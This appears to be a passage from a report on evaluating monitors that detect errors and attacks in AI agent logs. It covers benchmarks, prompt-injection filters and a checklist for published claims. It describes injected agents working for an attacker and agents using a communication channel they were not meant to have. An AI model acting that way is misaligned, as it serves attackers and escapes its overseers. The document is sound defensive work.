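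### MAADBench: labels from puzzles with known answers

In MAADBench, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, a program generates each escape-room puzzle with its correct answer. In one easy puzzle, an agent first has to find a note with two short programs and ignore a fake note whose code cannot run. A second agent works through the programs and gets 1,000,016. The first agent then has to choose a thermometer that reads 88 °C over a broken one that reads −218 °C, and a third agent adds the correct reading to 1,000,016. A program compares every action with the known answer. In the hardest rooms, solving one puzzle can lock or unlock others, so a planning agent has to find an order that doesn't leave the group stuck.

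The researchers generated 200 rooms and ran them with five underlying models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4), with and without tools for converting units. This produced 5,200 sessions for $394. Anyone can generate new rooms and run them with newer models, so the benchmark needn't become outdated.

The comparison of 25 detection methods used 17,180 labelled actions from the runs with the least randomness, and 19.68% of those actions were wrong. The language-model judges were four versions of Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

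| Labels available | Language-model judges, AUROC | Best other method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54–0.60 | Isolation forest | 0.54 |
| Normal actions only | Not tested | DOMINANT | 0.70 |
| A few anomalies | 0.57–0.63 | DeepSAD | 0.80 |
| All | Not tested | XGBoost | 0.88 |

"A few anomalies" means that DeepSAD received 5% of the labelled anomalies and the judges' prompt contained three normal and three anomalous examples. DeepSAD is a neural network that gathers normal examples around a central point and pushes labelled anomalies away from it. BlindGuard scored only 0.42 here, compared with 0.69 to 0.86 on attacks in its own paper. One likely reason is that the agents in an escape room have different jobs, which makes comparing them with their peers unreliable.

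The overall scores also hide a problem that becomes visible when each type of action has its own AUROC.

| Method | All actions together | Average over action types |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINANT | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| DeepSAD | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Error rates by type ranged from 0.5% for checking whether a puzzle was solved to 43% for the final calculation. A detector can therefore get a good overall score by giving every final calculation a high anomaly score, even if it can't tell right calculations from wrong ones. DOMINANT seems to have done something like this, since its average for single types is below 0.5. If refunds go wrong more often than emails at the shop, a detector could look useful there just by scoring all refunds higher, so the shop should calculate results separately for each tool.

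### Where detection was hardest

Choosing the wrong puzzle to solve next was the hardest error to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across all methods. Methods trained with full labels scored 0.71 to 0.87, but judges without examples scored 0.19 to 0.36, so they usually rated the bad choices as more normal than the good ones. A bad choice may look sensible when the group makes it and not block the room until two puzzles later.

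Results also depended on the underlying model. When the largest judge was given examples, its AUROC differed by up to 0.38 between models. The models also made different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 failed to pick the real clue in 54% of attempts but never chose a wrong puzzle, whereas GPT-5.4 nearly always found the clue but chose a wrong puzzle in 34% of attempts. Results from detectors trained with labels varied less, but their training data came from all five models. Ma and colleagues didn't test these detectors on a model missing from the training data, a test that Sanna's detectors failed.

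In many puzzles, one mistake led to others. On average, the methods caught 29% of the first errors in these chains, 47% of the middle errors and 29% of the last. But the four methods with full labels caught 64% to 68% of last errors and only 17% to 41% of first errors. With the support agent, such a detector would flag a rejected refund more often than the wrong account lookup that caused it. Stopping the agent at the first error can prevent the rest, so testers should report recall on first errors separately.

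The judges needed a lot of computation for what they achieved. When given examples, they had to read about 33,000 tokens per session. The largest version took 6.2 hours on a high-end graphics processor to read 1,345 sessions with and without examples, while most other methods took minutes. Ma and colleagues estimate that the judges cost about 100 times as much to run. A frontier model might detect more errors than the largest judge, which has 31 billion parameters, but it would also cost more.

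### What MAADBench leaves out

The anomalies in MAADBench are mistakes, not attacks or deliberate misconduct, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector would notice the thief's export. About a fifth of the actions are wrong, far more than the share of harmful sessions at most companies. The agents also follow a fixed sequence of steps, which is more regular than much real work.

The way the researchers split the data may inflate the trained methods' results. They put a random 80% of actions in the training set, so actions from one session could be in both the training and test sets. For many methods, an action's features include an embedding of everything the agents had written up to that point, so a training action's features could incorporate the text of an earlier test action from the same session. Because errors spread within a session, the training action's label would often be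 a clue to the test action's label. Putting all runs of a room in the same set would remove this advantage.

The researchers set each threshold to flag as many actions as there were anomalies in the test set, which gives the F1 scores a further advantage. The AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so they are the safer figures to take from this study.

### Anomalies written by language models

Real attacks are scarce, so researchers often use a language model to generate anomalies. These can be easier to detect than real ones because the generation process adds patterns of its own.

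In *Trajectory Guard*, for example, the steps that GPT-5 inserted made every anomalous session longer than its original, so a detector could flag these sessions by length alone. *Trajectory Guard* also acknowledges that relying on anomalies from GPT-5 "risks circularity". Because one language model produced the test anomalies, a detector can do well by recognising the kinds that model produces, even if real failures look different.

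In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) measured several such marks in their own data. Their benchmark has 12,536 sessions, all written by one open model, with a label for each of 71,024 steps. They trained a simple statistical model on surface features to see how much a detector could achieve without following the sequence of events.

| Type of attack | What the agent does after reading the injection | Caught by the simple model |
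|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | Works for the attacker until the session ends | 88.0% |
| Delayed execution | Continues the user's task for a while, then takes a step for the attacker | 23.1% |
| Partial hijack | Takes one or two steps for the attacker, then returns to the user's task | 8.2% |

The simple model would have scored well on a test made up mostly of full hijacks. DriftNet, trained on the same benchmark, caught 98.6% of partial hijacks and 93.2% of delayed executions, with an overall F1 of 0.983.

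Even that result should be read with caution. Each session is set in an invented world with a named user, an organisation and a list of contacts. Some worlds appeared mainly in attacked sessions and others mainly in harmless ones, so the world alone was enough to classify a session correctly about 86% of the time. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had kept the training and test tasks separate, but that didn't remove this clue. They designed four of DriftNet's features to ignore identities, though its text embeddings could still contain them. The shop should also check whether a customer's name or an account number alone predicts the labels in its test data.

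The labels can also be wrong. Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all of DriftNet's errors and found that in 9 of its 12 missed attacks, the step labelled as the injection contained no legible instruction. A language model that had screened the sessions for the benchmark misclassified harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

Artificial anomalies are more useful when they differ only slightly from normal behaviour. *LLM as an Algorithmist* (2025), which deals with tables of numbers rather than agent logs, created anomalies by altering normal examples near the edge of the normal range. Training on these gave detectors a tighter boundary, whereas randomly generated outliers sometimes made detectors worse. For the shop, a real refund session with only the account number changed, from 90217 to 90271, would be a much better test than a million-dollar refund, which is easy to detect.

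Sanna required backdoored sessions to have at least two features more than one standard deviation from the normal average, to try to make them distinguishable. This rule could inflate recall by excluding the subtlest attacks, but it probably had little effect with 51 features. If the features follow bell curves, an ordinary session will have about 16 that far from the average.

### Recorded incidents and red-team exercises

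The shop can plant an instruction in a test ticket and let its real agent respond in a copy of the shop's systems, instead of asking a language model to write an attacked session. The log then contains the agent's own wording, real tool results and realistic delays. The shop should also run the same ticket without the planted instruction, so that both sessions come from the same software and differ only in the attack and its effects.

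A red team can also find attack routes that nobody thought to include in a generator's instructions. The red team that tested TraceAegis, for example, hid text in a configuration file. Recorded incidents add behaviour that nobody designed for a test. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, hundreds of agents used a communication channel that they weren't supposed to have. A program that inserts one to three wrong steps into a normal session couldn't have produced anything similar.

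Incidents are few, and the known ones are those that somebody noticed. Red-team attacks are limited to what the team thought of. An agent or attacker may also stay within normal patterns, so recall measured on past cases is best treated as an upper limit on recall against agents or attackers that do this.

A test on attack logs also needs harmless sessions from the same agents and period. *Trajectory Guard* included none in its test on recorded failures, where two language-model judges reached 100% recall, the same as a detector that flags everything would.

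### Why false alarms have to be measured on the shop's own traffic

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, October 2026) evaluated 15 prompt-injection detectors and shows how misleading a test on the wrong kind of harmless data can be. These detectors are content filters rather than behavioural detectors, but the same difficulty arises when they check the results of an agent's tools.

Liu needed tool results that were certain to be harmless. Two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and tau-bench, provide the correct tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without any language model and recorded the results. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled every changed result as injected. The table shows five of the filters, with false alarms at their default thresholds. To measure recall, Liu set each filter's threshold separately for each benchmark, to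 give 1% false alarms.

| Filter | False alarms: ordinary text | False alarms: AgentDojo | False alarms: tau-bench | Recall: AgentDojo | Recall: tau-bench | Recall: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23% | 19% | 5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61% | 22% | 5% |
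| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82% | 100% | 38% |

Ordinary text here means emails, web pages and software documentation. BIPIA is a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. False-alarm rates on tool results ranged from 0% to over 90%, and the rates on ordinary text didn't predict them. ProtectAI v2 looked acceptable on ordinary text but flagged two-thirds of the harmless results in tau-bench. Qualifire Sentinel looked acceptable on tool results but not on ordinary text. PIGuard gave its highest possible injection score to a harmless message confirming a password update.

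ProtectAI v2 flagged only 30% of the results in AgentDojo, but it would have stopped 69% of the tasks if a single flagged result were enough to stop one.

PIGuard is another example of why recall should be reported at a fixed false-alarm rate. On the AgentDojo test with attacks, it caught nearly three-quarters of the injected results at its default threshold and flagged 20% of the harmless ones. Its F1 at that threshold was about 0.73, but it caught only 2% of the injected results when the false-alarm rate was held to 1%.

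PIGuard's 95% on BIPIA, by contrast, seems to reflect training on similar inputs. Liu found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA in its published training data. The attacks in the test weren't among them, but they came from the same source and were inserted into the same kinds of text. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data that could be inspected. That data did include instructions planted in tool results, so the form of the training data seems to have mattered more than the particular attacks.

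The formatting of tool results can affect a detector's accuracy. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's tool results cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20% to 7%, with about the same recall. A detector that reads text should therefore be retested whenever the log format changes.

The filters ranked fairly similarly on the two agent benchmarks by false-alarm rate, but not by recall. Both benchmarks use simulated tools, so the rates at a real company could differ. Liu also chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless results used in the test, which favours the filters. Liu, the study's only author, used an AI assistant to write the code and draft the paper, but published the code and scores so that others can check them.

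To test a content filter, the shop can repeat Liu's procedure using the correct tool calls from its reviewed tickets. Testing a behavioural detector requires complete sessions, because its false alarms depend on what the agent does. The shop can run such a detector silently for a few weeks, without letting it block anything, and have reviewers read a sample of the sessions it would have flagged. This trial should include a software release and the end of a month, when unusual but legitimate work is common.

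### A checklist for published claims

The right-hand column applies the checklist to the F1 of 0.92 that *Trajectory Guard* reports. The answers support only the claim that the model can distinguish plans with steps inserted by GPT-5 from untouched plans in the same two collections.

| Question | Answer for *Trajectory Guard* |
|---|---|
| What counts as an anomaly: an error, an attack or anything rare? | Wrong steps that GPT-5 inserted |
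| Does the detector score actions, sessions or agents? | Whole sessions |
| Which labels did it need, including for the threshold? | Normal sessions for training, artificial anomalies for the threshold |
| Were new tasks, later dates and other underlying models kept for the test? | The test sessions were new, but the paper reports no division by task, date or model |
| How many harmless sessions were in the test, and where did they come from? | 1,000, from the same two collections as the training data |
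| What was the false-alarm rate? | Not reported; about 5% by calculation |
| What was recall at a rate that reviewers could afford? | Not reported |
| Could something trivial, such as length, explain the result? | Possibly, since inserted steps make sessions longer; the paper reports no test of length alone |
| Do the results hold for each kind of session? | F1 fell from 0.96 for the shortest sessions to 0.87 for the longest |
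| Did the test include real incidents, with harmless sessions from the same source? | It included recorded failures, but no harmless sessions to go with them |
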